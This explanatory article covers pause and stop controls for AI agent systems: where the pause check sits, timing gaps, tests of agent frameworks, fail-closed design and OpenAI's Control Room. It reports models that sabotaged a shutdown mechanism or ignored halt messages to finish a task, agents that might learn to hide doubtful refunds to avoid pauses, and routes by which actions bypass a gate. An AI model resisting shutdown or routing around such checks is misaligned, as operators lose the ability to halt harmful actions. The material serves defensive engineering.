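# Pause controls for automated agent systems

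## What a pause is and what it acts on

A pause control lets a person stop a running automated system from acting until a person lets it continue. During the pause, the system stays on and keeps its place in the work, but it changes nothing in the outside world. Any automated system can have a pause control, but the need has become more pressing because of AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions over many steps. An agent's mistakes can do more than misinform a reader, as a chatbot's might. For example, an agent with access to a payment account can send money to the wrong people for hours.

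Lawmakers have begun to address pause controls, mostly as a means of stopping a system. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but as the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies that build the strongest models to maintain a working way to shut them down. Halting a model can disrupt services that depend on it, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility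 in a list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that the AI system was not stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. This figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop harmful systems, because a system halted in time may never cause a harm worth reporting. Incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for a stop, while legal authority was the more common gap in informational harms such as deepfakes and fraud.

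### Once round the loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary program that sends it input, runs the tools specified in its output and returns the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) distinguishes the two by treating the model's reply as a request and leaving the harness to decide whether to carry it out.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness sends this message to the model, along with a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The model replies with a structured request to call the refund tool for $40 on this order. No refund has been issued yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself and that some other program has to do it.

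The harness then runs the refund tool, which contacts the payment provider. Once the provider captures the payment, the shop can no longer take it back alone. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, calls this the commit point and counts an effect as having happened only then, such as when an email is handed off for delivery or a payment is captured. Computing the amount and submitting the request to a checking component are both preparation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) splits the loop into seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the log entry, and also treats the commit point as the most important boundary. The system can block an action locally until it commits, but after that somebody has to compensate for it, here by asking the customer for the money back.

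When the tool returns "refund accepted", the harness adds that result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then asks for the next tool, perhaps one that emails the customer. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, which covers everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply. A person who reads only the messages and replies therefore misses most of what the agent does.

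Some tools run outside the operator's harness. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it. A pause check in the shop's harness would then come too late to stop it.

Work also waits outside the loop. Emails pile up in an inbox, large refunds queue for human review, and a message sent while the agent is busy may wait for the next turn. Perez compares halting an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to close things in order, because scheduled tasks and instructions in transit remain after the agent stops. Anyone who wants to pause "the system" has to account for these too.

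### Four kinds of intervention

People use "pause", "stop" and "kill switch" loosely for four different interventions, which differ in who starts them, what survives and how they end.

| Intervention | What starts it | What survives | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A person | The running program, its context and the waiting work | A person lifts it |
| Permanent stop | Usually a person | Stored records, but not the running program | It does not end; somebody has to start the program afresh |
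| Approval request | The harness, when the agent reaches a sensitive action | Everything, including the agent's other work | A person approves or rejects that one action |
| Throttle | An automatic rule, when a measured quantity crosses a limit | Everything, though work slows or some of it bounces | The rule relaxes when the quantity falls |

Software build systems clearly show the difference between a pause and a permanent stop. Buildkite makes software that hands jobs such as compiling and testing code to a fleet of worker programs, which it calls agents, though they need no language model. When an administrator stops a worker, it refuses new jobs and shuts down, and by default its current job is cancelled, according to Buildkite's *Agents API*. A paused worker finishes its current job and keeps running, but receives no new ones. Other workers in the same queue pick up the new jobs, or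 the jobs wait.

Some teams run workers on rented cloud machines that terminate when the worker exits, so stopping a misbehaving worker destroys the machine an engineer would want to examine. A pause keeps the idle worker and its machine running. Buildkite recommends pausing for this purpose, and for maintenance such as clearing out temporary files, in *Pausing and resuming individual agents*, the notice that introduced the feature.

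Some details of this design are worrying for anyone copying it for AI agents. Each pause has a timeout, five minutes by default according to Buildkite's *Pause and resume an agent*, and Buildkite's command reference confirms that the worker resumes automatically when the timeout expires. This is sensible if the worker was paused for a disk clean-up, but alarming if it was paused over a suspected fraud. The component that adds machines to Buildkite's cloud fleet also counts paused workers as available, so it doesn't replace them and capacity drops.

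The bigger problem is that Buildkite's pause stops new jobs from starting but lets a started job run to its end, whatever it does. This is usually fine for compiling code. But an AI agent whose job is a single turn with hundreds of tool calls could issue hundreds of refunds before the job ends. A useful pause for agents must therefore apply to each action, not just to each job.

Other products also distinguish pausing from ending. Atlassian's *Disabling or deleting an agent* explains that an administrator of Bamboo, another build system, can disable a worker and later re-enable it, but has to rebuild a deleted worker from scratch. Redis Field Engineering's *tt interrupt* is a command for pausing a running agent. The agent's process sleeps and checks every five seconds for a signal to resume, so it keeps its context. That context is valuable for an agent built on a language model because it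 can include a half-finished conversation with a customer and whether a refund has already gone out.

An approval request is much narrower. The harness prompts a person to approve or reject one action and waits for the answer. Other work may continue in the meantime, and Khan found agent frameworks in which a parallel action took effect while a person was still considering the request. People also get worse at catching dangerous actions as they answer more prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of them refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more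 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care when the damage would be theirs. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% within a session is what one would expect from people who approve prompts all day. Experienced users seem to have shifted to letting Claude Code run without approving each step and interrupting it more often when something looks wrong, according to an Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. As automated checks replace the prompts, interruption becomes a larger share of the control that people still exercise, and it depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong.

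A throttle can act without anyone noticing a problem. Stephen Bigelow's guide to AI kill switches for TechTarget describes "rate governors" that track an agent's calls and spending and restrict the agent when either gets too high. These limits measure how much an agent does, not whether it should be doing it, so a throttle would only slow an agent that is sending refunds to the wrong people.

The vocabulary has not settled, which causes confusion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* uses "pause" for any suspension until a stated condition resolves, which may be another automated check, and uses "escalate" for asking a human. Anthropic's interface returns a "paused" turn when its server-side loop hits an iteration limit, and the customer's program continues by sending the conversation back. Neither fits the sense used here, because neither requires a person to set or lift the pause.

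### Fifty agents and one button

Suppose the online shop runs 50 agents that read customers' emails, issue refunds through a payment provider and write the replies. Refunds above a set amount and cases the agents cannot settle go to a review queue, where a small team of people approves or rejects them. One operator monitors the whole system and has a pause control. The operator notices refunds going out for goods that customers never sent back, and presses pause.

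Bigelow describes a similar case, in which a support agent issues refunds outside the shop's policy, and suggests a kill switch that disables the agent, revokes its access to tools and forcibly stops its sessions. This would stop the refunds, but it would also cut off 50 agents mid-conversation, when the cause may be one badly worded policy document that somebody could fix in ten minutes.

The operator wants something milder, roughly as follows. Once they press pause, no refund or email from any of the 50 agents leaves the shop, but the agents' conversations stay intact. New emails still arrive and wait, as does any large refund a reviewer approves during the pause. Nothing restarts until the operator, or a colleague with the same authority, allows it. Afterwards, somebody can look up exactly what went out and what did not.

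These are reasonable things to expect, and shipping software often fails to deliver them. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks against a similar set of expectations and found that none of them met it in full. The operator's afternoon can go wrong in several ways:

1. Refunds go out anyway. An agent may have started one just before the operator pressed, which makes it an in-flight action, or the refund may take a route that has no check on it. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a harness of Joshi's own making, the harness reported at once that the command had aborted. The command ran on and finished its work, in three runs out of three.
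2. The check itself breaks. The database that holds the pause record goes down, and the software has to either carry on without knowing or refuse everything.
3. The agents receive a refusal and treat it as a passing fault. They retry, or they look for another way to send the money.
4. The wrong person lifts the pause, or a timer does. Or the right person lifts it and the backlog goes out in one burst, with some customers getting their refund twice.
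5. The next morning nobody can establish who paused what, when, or which refunds had already gone.
6. Nobody presses the button in time, because nobody saw the review queue growing. Alternatively an automatic rule trips on an ordinary busy day and halts a shop that had nothing wrong with it.
7. The company later trains its agents on records of that afternoon, and they come to behave differently because of the pause.

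### Two separate questions

Only the last item on that list concerns learning. The others concern whether the control stops the system, which depends on programs, permissions and credentials. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. A person can therefore halt the system at that program, by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This matters because, in experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism within a single run to finish a task. The obvious safeguard is a check that the agent cannot reach.

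In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied whether being stopped by people changes how a learning system behaves. In Perez's summary, they showed that a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them out. Only some learning algorithms can be made "safely interruptible", which means roughly that interruptions do not teach the agent to do either.

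The shop could get one of these right and the other wrong. Its gate, the component that must admit every action before it takes effect, might hold back every refund while the company retrains the agents each month on logs that score a paused afternoon as a failure. The agents could then learn to act in ways that lead to fewer pauses, and hiding a doubtful refund from the operator would reduce pauses as effectively as not issuing it. Alternatively, the agents might learn nothing from the pause, but the shop might still pay out forty refunds after the operator pressed the button because the payment provider already had the requests.

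## Where the pause check has to sit

A pause record only works if some program reads it and holds back the refund. The shop could put that check in the prompt, at the start of each job, in the harness loop, at the model server, or at the last point before the money moves.

### From the prompt to the payment

The easiest place to put a pause check is the prompt, because the operator only has to add a message telling the agents to stop. But agents can ignore the message, as two older OpenAI models did in all 40 trials that Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* A check at the start of each job, like Buildkite's, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can't stop a job that is already running.

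A check in the harness loop can stop individual actions if it runs often enough. Suppose the model's reply contains five refunds and the harness checks only once, before starting on the reply. If the operator presses pause after the first refund, the other four still go out. According to Joshi, checking before every tool start and every new model request prevents this. The harness also has to withdraw any approval request still on a reviewer's screen, because otherwise a late click on "Allow" can run the action after the pause.

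In *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistants, the agent's code calls a checkpoint function between actions. During a pause, the function does not return until a person resumes the session. This avoids killing a program halfway through an update. But an action already under way still finishes, and code that doesn't call the checkpoint will keep running during a pause.

A harness check inside the loop can be very reliable. Munirathinam's version, which ended the loop when a halt message appeared, stopped all 120 runs across six models. But a check there does not stop a scheduled job that issues refunds by another route, or a tool that runs on the model provider's servers.

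The model server is a natural place for the pause check if you are the company serving the model, since one check there reaches every customer's agents (the next section covers OpenAI's). It works poorly for the shop because the harness can keep running the tool calls it has already received after the server stops answering. The harness may also switch to a backup model from another provider, as harnesses often do in an outage.

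The pause check has to sit at the last point before an action takes effect. In a shop that issues refunds, this is the component that sends refund requests to the payment provider. A check there stops refunds from an agent, a retry or a forgotten scheduled job, as long as they all go through that component. With only this check, however, 50 agents could spend the whole pause preparing refunds that cannot be sent. A sensible design would also check in the agent loop to avoid that wasted work, but rely on the final check to block the refunds.

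### The gap between checking and acting

Even a well-placed check can run too early. Suppose the harness checks the pause record at 0 milliseconds, finds no pause and starts preparing a refund. The operator presses pause at 10 milliseconds. The refund takes effect at 50 milliseconds, during the pause, even though every component worked as intended. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

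Even in a gap of 40 milliseconds, each of the 50 agents could have a refund under way. The gap can also be much longer. A model may spend several seconds generating text between looking something up and acting on it, and an approved refund may sit in a queue for an hour. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval. One product ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, and in another advisory for the same product, a queued action still ran after the policy had tightened.

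Moving the check later shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. If the harness checks again at 49 milliseconds, the operator can still press pause at 49.5. Adding a version number to the pause record closes the gap. The number goes up by one whenever somebody pauses or resumes, and each refund request includes the number that was current when the harness checked.

| Time | Event | Pause record | Number on the refund |
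|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The harness checks and lets the refund proceed | Running, version 7 | 7 |
| 10 ms | The operator presses pause | Paused, version 8 | 7 |
| 50 ms | The gate compares the numbers and refuses | Paused, version 8 | 7 |

The comparison and the effect must be one indivisible, or atomic, operation. A database can do this by locking the pause record, comparing the numbers, writing the refund and releasing the lock, so that a pause takes effect either before the whole operation or after it. The gate must also check whether the system is paused, because a refund prepared during the pause would carry the number 8 and pass the comparison.

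A version number lets the gate detect a pause that has already ended, which a plain "paused" flag cannot do. If the operator pauses at 10 milliseconds and a colleague resumes at 40, the flag reads "running" again at 50, and a gate that checked only the flag would let the old refund through. The version is by then 9, so the gate refuses the refund and the agent has to prepare it again, following any rules the operator changed in between. Version numbers also settle the order of events that share a millisecond. Joshi counts requests by sequence number rather than timestamp when testing a stop, for a similar reason.

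Whether the gate catches a pause depends on which version it compares. Many services already support a version check on the thing being changed, such as a customer's order, to prevent two people from overwriting each other's edits. A pause does not change the order, so that check passes. Santos-Grueiro tested this by keeping a support ticket and its approval in separate services and withdrawing the approval while the ticket stayed at version 7. A version check on the ticket let the change through every time. Rereading the approval just before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed every one that fell between the rereading and the write. Santos-Grueiro deliberately timed those withdrawals to fall in that gap, so the results show which designs can fail, but not how often they would.

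Neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents rereads the approval policy or the outside state when a tool runs. In one set of LangChain tests, the owner of a ticket changed something after the model requested a write, and a person then approved the request. LangChain applied all 28 of these writes. In matching runs, an adapter that checked the current state at execution refused all 28.

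Atomic operations are straightforward when one database holds both the pause record and the thing being changed. When two services hold them, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation. The service that controls permission issues a short-lived, single-use token for one exact action, and the other service uses up the token in the same operation as the change. A pause can stop new tokens, but an issued token can still be used until it expires. A pause can therefore take effect late by up to the token's lifetime, plus a small allowance for clock differences.

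If the life is too short, legitimate actions expire before they finish. In a desktop test with sixteen workers, no action finished within a 10-millisecond life. On cloud machines, with the workers changing different items, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and all finished within a second. A shop that chose 100 milliseconds would have to retry a few legitimate refunds that expired, which seems acceptable for a pause that is at most a tenth of a second late.

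A payment provider will not usually read the shop's pause record or accept its tokens, so the shop can last stop a refund just before sending it. At that point, the gate can compare versions and mark the refund as sent in one database operation. A refund marked just before the pause may still reach the provider just after it, but the operator can look up which refunds this affects.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) also shortens the time between check and action, by merging the tool that checks something and the tool that acts on it so that the model doesn't spend time thinking between the two. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls on agents, has the final component recheck the current state even when an earlier component has issued a permit, because somebody may have revoked the permission since.

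### Six frameworks tested without a model

Most developers do not build any of this themselves. They use an agent framework, a library that supplies the harness along with ready-made ways to ask for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan tested whether these controls stop effects, and broke the expectation of a stop into four clauses:

- B1: while a run waits for a person's decision, none of its gated effects happens.
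- B2: an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- B3: when the run resumes, each effect happens at most once.
- B4: once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run lands.

No framework formally guaranteed all of this. Khan infers the clauses from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing "graph execution" rather than one branch of it. Maintainers could reasonably reply that some of the behaviour is intended, but that would probably not reassure an operator who has just rejected a payment.

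Each test was a small workflow of ordinary functions, with no language model. The "effect" was a line added to a log, so Khan could see exactly when it happened and how often. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test. The results are therefore repeatable, and any failure can be attributed to the framework, but the tests don't measure how often real agents would encounter such failures.

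| Framework | Does a parallel action run during an approval pause? | Does an earlier action repeat on resuming? | Does an action land after cancellation? | Does an action land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
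| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No; it rejects time limits on blocking tools |
| CrewAI | It has no approval gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout error appears only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The repeats happen because LangGraph and its JavaScript version rerun a unit of work from its beginning after an approval, including any payment it made before requesting approval. The three frameworks that avoid this save completed work and reuse it. A later section covers how to resume without repeating effects.

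Whether cancelling a tool call stops the tool depends on how the tool runs. Python can interrupt a cooperative task while it waits for something, and the frameworks tested with such tasks cancelled them cleanly. A blocking tool usually runs on a separate worker thread, which Python does not interrupt, so the caller sees "cancelled" while the thread keeps running and may, for example, still send an email. JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its standard form of pending work, so in LangGraph.js even the cooperative tool kept running after it was cancelled.

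The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested the usual workaround of setting a deadline in the surrounding program. The OpenAI toolkit does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt. This is a good solution because the developer learns that the limit won't work while writing the program, rather than after a payment has gone through.

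### How an action slips past an approval

The first column of the table is the most serious, because it defeats the purpose of asking a person. The five implementations with a gate before execution organise their work quite differently. LangGraph and LangGraph.js advance in rounds, LlamaIndex passes events, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several handlers at once, and OpenAI's toolkit runs the tool calls in one model reply in parallel. All five fail in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent asks in one reply for a large refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way:

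1. The framework starts the refund and the email as two parallel branches of one step.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval gate and suspends itself.
3. The gate has no hold over the email branch, which carries on and sends the email.
4. The step ends, and only then does the framework return control to the program that can deliver a person's decision.
5. The reviewer reads the request and rejects the refund. The customer already has the email.

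The email goes out before anybody can answer, so a faster reviewer would not help. Khan confirmed this with a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and it made no difference.

To check that the failure was not limited to a few contrived examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and up to three effects. All 577 effects in the same round as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 effects downstream of the gate ran, nor did the 331 on parallel branches that were due in a later round. So when a gate suspends, LangGraph finishes the current round but does not start another.

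Khan then tested agents run by real models on three tasks likely to trigger the problem. An effect occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs on LangGraph: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. Rates with GPT-4o were similar on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

In every run where the model requested the sensitive action alongside a harmless one, the sensitive action ran without waiting for approval. Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so this was almost certain to happen once the model grouped its calls, as Khan more or less concedes. If the shop puts the approval directly before the refund, the refund will wait, as the 363 downstream effects did. Any other action the agent requests at the same time could still run before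 approval.

The problem nearly disappeared on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. None of the 71 batches that contained an action needing approval also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions in one batch in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did.

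But when Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that naturally call for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both together in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's own reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. "Refund the customer and tell them" also calls for two actions, so the benchmark should not reassure the shop much. GPT-4o is also an old model, and any new release could change the tendency to act one step at a time.

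Frameworks can also lose actions that a person has approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that this could happen when Google's agent toolkit handled several approvals in parallel, because of how the toolkit combined the replies.

### Would a sturdier engine help?

An obvious response is to move the agent onto software built for long-running work, such as Temporal. Temporal records each completed activity so that a workflow interrupted by a crash can resume where it stopped. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal.

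The journal prevented repeated effects. When Khan shut down the worker after an effect and had a fresh one replay the whole history, the effect still happened only once. But a parallel activity ran while the workflow waited for approval, just as in the agent frameworks. An activity that ran past its time limit also completed its effect. Cancellation worked only if the activity regularly sent a "heartbeat" to Temporal, because an activity receives cancellations through its heartbeats.

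Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and does not suggest that a wait in one branch will hold up another, so Khan does not count these results as contradicting it. But they mean that a shop could rebuild its entire system on Temporal and still send the email.

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can make every consequential action wait for every approval in its step, which gives up much of the benefit of running the branches in parallel. It can let some actions run before those approvals are decided. Or it can hold each action at a component outside the step's schedule, which releases the action only after checking the current approval decisions. A framework could build that component in, but Khan put it in a separate program because companies often run several frameworks and cannot wait for each to be fixed.

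### A gate outside the framework

The program is called SoundGate. A 22-line Python wrapper around each tool submits the action to the gate before performing it. The submission includes the run's identity, a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then makes its checks in a fixed order. It refuses the action if somebody has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise the gate releases the action, and the wrapper performs it.

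A hold applies to one action, so the agent can go on reading and planning. No effects escaped in the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, and SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it released all 20 legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each.

Khan also formally verified the gate's logic. Khan used Verus, which proves properties of programs, to check a model of the logic for one request at a time. An exhaustive search with the model checker TLC covered about 75 million states of a small system, with requests arriving in any order, and found no violation. A third proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions. These three checks apply to a mathematical model of the gate. To connect the model to the real code, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no disagreement. Khan also used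 another tool to try every possible interleaving of two threads in three small tests of the code itself.

Random testing exposed a bug that could release the same held action twice. Model checking later found another, in which a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected.

SoundGate lacks two things the shop needs. The first is a pause that covers a whole run and that a person can lift. The only order that covers a whole run is cancellation, which is final, so such a pause would need its own check at the top of the list. The second is a way to stop an action after the gate releases it but before the wrapper performs it. If the gate releases an action at 0 milliseconds and the action takes effect at 50 milliseconds, a stop at 10 milliseconds will not prevent it. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot stop a released action. Doing so requires the atomic version check,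 at a component that both decides and acts.

### Every route has to pass through the gate

These results hold only for actions that go through the gate. Security engineers call the requirement that every attempt at a protected action go through the check "complete mediation". It is hard to achieve. *CONTINUITY* lists routes that can bypass a check, including a second name for the same tool, direct calls to a provider's software library, browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery procedures. In one test of its prototype, an effect takes such a route and commits immediately, even though all the cryptographic checks on the normal route remain intact.

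The shop might guard its refund tool but forget that an agent with a browser can log in to the payment provider's website. *CONTINUITY* therefore recommends testing which effects an agent can cause, instead of going through the list of registered tools. A model could also bypass the pause check by making up a tool name, if the harness passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler. Llama 3.3 made up tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs.

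Wrapping each tool by hand works only if developers don't miss any. Khan supplies a program that scans the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls assembled at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. A stronger approach is to use the operating system to isolate the tools on a network where they can reach only the gate. Khan tested this setup, and the five Python frameworks still worked. If a developer forgets a wrapper, the tool's connection fails with an error on first use. In an ordinary setup, an unwrapped tool could make a payment without raising any error.

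Network isolation does not stop a tool from writing a file to a shared folder, where another program picks it up and acts on it. In Khan's tests, further operating-system restrictions closed this route and two similar ones. These restrictions do not affect tools that run on the model provider's own servers, which the shop would have to switch off or do without during a pause.

There may be a simpler safeguard for refunds. If only the gate holds the payment provider's credentials, an agent that bypasses the gate can't issue a refund. This also applies to an agent using the browser, as long as the browser isn't already logged in to the provider's site.

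## What happens when the pause state cannot be read

A gate can enforce a pause only if it can read the pause record. If the database holding that record is down when an agent requests a refund, the gate cannot check whether a pause is in effect. It either refuses the refund (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open).

### Five ways to get no answer

Programs often fail open because nobody considered what should happen when the pause state cannot be read. Suppose the shop's gate requests the pause record from a pause service before each refund. That request can go wrong in at least five ways, and in each of them ordinary code would send the money.

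| What goes wrong | How ordinary code lets the refund through | What a fail-closed gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The pause service is down | It catches the connection error, logs it and moves on | Refuses the refund |
| The reply is late | It stops waiting after a second and carries on | Refuses at the deadline and ignores any answer that arrives afterwards |
| The record is missing | It looks for a pause, finds none and concludes that nobody has paused | Refuses, because a healthy system always has a record that reads "running" or "paused" |
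| The record is unreadable | It tests whether the state equals "paused", and a blank field does not | Proceeds only if the state equals "running" |
| The gate has just restarted | It starts with its pause setting at "off" | Refuses until it has read the record |

A missing record is the easiest of these cases to get wrong. Many designs create a record when somebody pauses the agents and delete it when somebody resumes them, so an empty result normally means that the agents are not paused. But the result is also empty if somebody deletes the record by accident or points the gate at the wrong database. Storing an explicit "running" record fixes this with almost no extra work.

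Failing closed does not help when the gate quickly receives a well-formed answer that is out of date. Databases often keep several copies of their data, and a copy that lags behind may still return "running, version 7" after the operator's pause has created version 8. The gate can reject the older answer if it has already received version 8, but otherwise it needs to read from the main copy.

### Why refusal is the usual default

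Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic form of this rule in 1975, in a list of principles for protecting information in computers. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. A system should deny access by default and grant it only when there is a reason to.

Part of their argument is that people notice some mistakes more readily than others. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse legitimate requests, and somebody soon complains. A mechanism that blocks access tends to fail by letting requests through, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

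If a gate wrongly refuses refunds, the operator will call within minutes. But if it can no longer read the pause record and fails open, it will behave correctly on every day without a pause. The shop might use the pause only once a month, and the operator would discover the fault only on pressing the button, when they need the pause to work.

### Permissions that run out

A pause service can communicate a pause to a gate in two basic ways. It can send a stop order, and the gate keeps running unless it receives one. Or it can grant a short permission, such as "you may act for the next 30 seconds", which the gate has to keep renewing. If the network connection fails, a gate that relies on stop orders keeps running indefinitely, while a gate with the short permission stops within 30 seconds.

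If permissions expire unless renewed, the service can also pause an agent by not renewing them, so the pause doesn't depend on any message getting through. Buildkite's pause has a timer too, but the worker resumes work when it expires.

Computer scientists call such a permission a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed it for a different problem, keeping copies of files consistent across several computers. A computer holding a copy may rely on it for a fixed term. Before another computer can change the file, the server must get the holder's approval or wait for the term to end, so a crashed holder can delay the change only until then.

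Gray and Cheriton claimed that failures affect the design's performance but not its correctness. For the shop, that would mean losing some working time when the network breaks, but no refunds would go out during a pause. The claim covers only "non-Byzantine" failures, in which machines crash or lose messages. It does not cover a machine that behaves arbitrarily, such as a gate whose faulty code ignores the expiry time.

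Leases also assume that the clocks involved differ only slightly, as student notes on *Leases* point out. If the gate's clock is five minutes behind the service's, the gate treats a permission that should have expired at noon as valid until 12:05. The gate can avoid most of this error by timing the permission with its own stopwatch, started when it sent the request. Then only a difference in how fast the clocks run matters, and over 30 seconds that is normally tiny.

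A system that stops because its permission expired is not paused in the sense used here, because no person stopped it. It can reasonably restart by itself once the service is back and the record reads "running". If the outage destroyed the record, nobody knows whether a pause was in force, so a person should decide whether to restart the system.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a large system that fails closed. Control Room is a central service that tracks the jobs in OpenAI's research that use model output, and it can stop any of them. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence, which goes roughly like this:

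1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
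3. The engine asks Control Room whether this job may continue. If it may, the engine generates the output and sends it back.
4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and can still ask for output. The engine checks the identifier again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

If a fault or an attacker takes Control Room down, the engines refuse every request until it is working again, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI introduced this rule first for research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

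OpenAI put the check in the engines rather than in the jobs' own code because many researchers write that code and change it often, whereas the engines have a small number of uniform code paths (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. The job must still use an engine that makes the check, and OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

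Research is a fairly easy place to fail closed. If Control Room breaks, experiments stall and expensive chips sit idle, but no customer loses a service, because Control Room does not cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. Those systems have their own means of taking a model down. It is hard to judge how disruptive Control Room is in practice because, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

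### What the 35 seconds cover

OpenAI says that Control Room stops a job from making further progress within 35 seconds of receiving a stop instruction. The delay comes from caching. Checking with Control Room on every request would create too much traffic, so a caching layer stores recent permissions and reuses them until they expire. If Control Room stops a job just after the cache stores a permission, the job can continue until that permission expires. A cache lifetime of 30 seconds plus five seconds for everything else would fit the published figure, but that split is a guess.

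The 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which can be much longer. NDTV reported that an OpenAI training run in September 2026 continued for about two and a half hours after a monitor had flagged it.

They also leave out anything the job is already doing. If a model has written a script and the job has started it, the script can finish without the model.

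### How long a pause can take

The same reasoning gives a limit for any system that uses cached permissions. It needs three quantities:

- *D*, the delivery delay: the longest time from the operator pressing pause to the service refusing new permissions.
- *L*, the cache lifetime: the longest time for which a gate may reuse a permission.
- *A*, the longest in-flight action: the longest time from the gate admitting an action to the action taking effect.

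Suppose the operator presses pause at time zero. In the worst case, the gate renews its permission just before time *D*, and can use it until *D + L*. It admits one last refund just before that permission expires, and the refund takes effect *A* later. So the last refund goes out no later than

**D + L + A**

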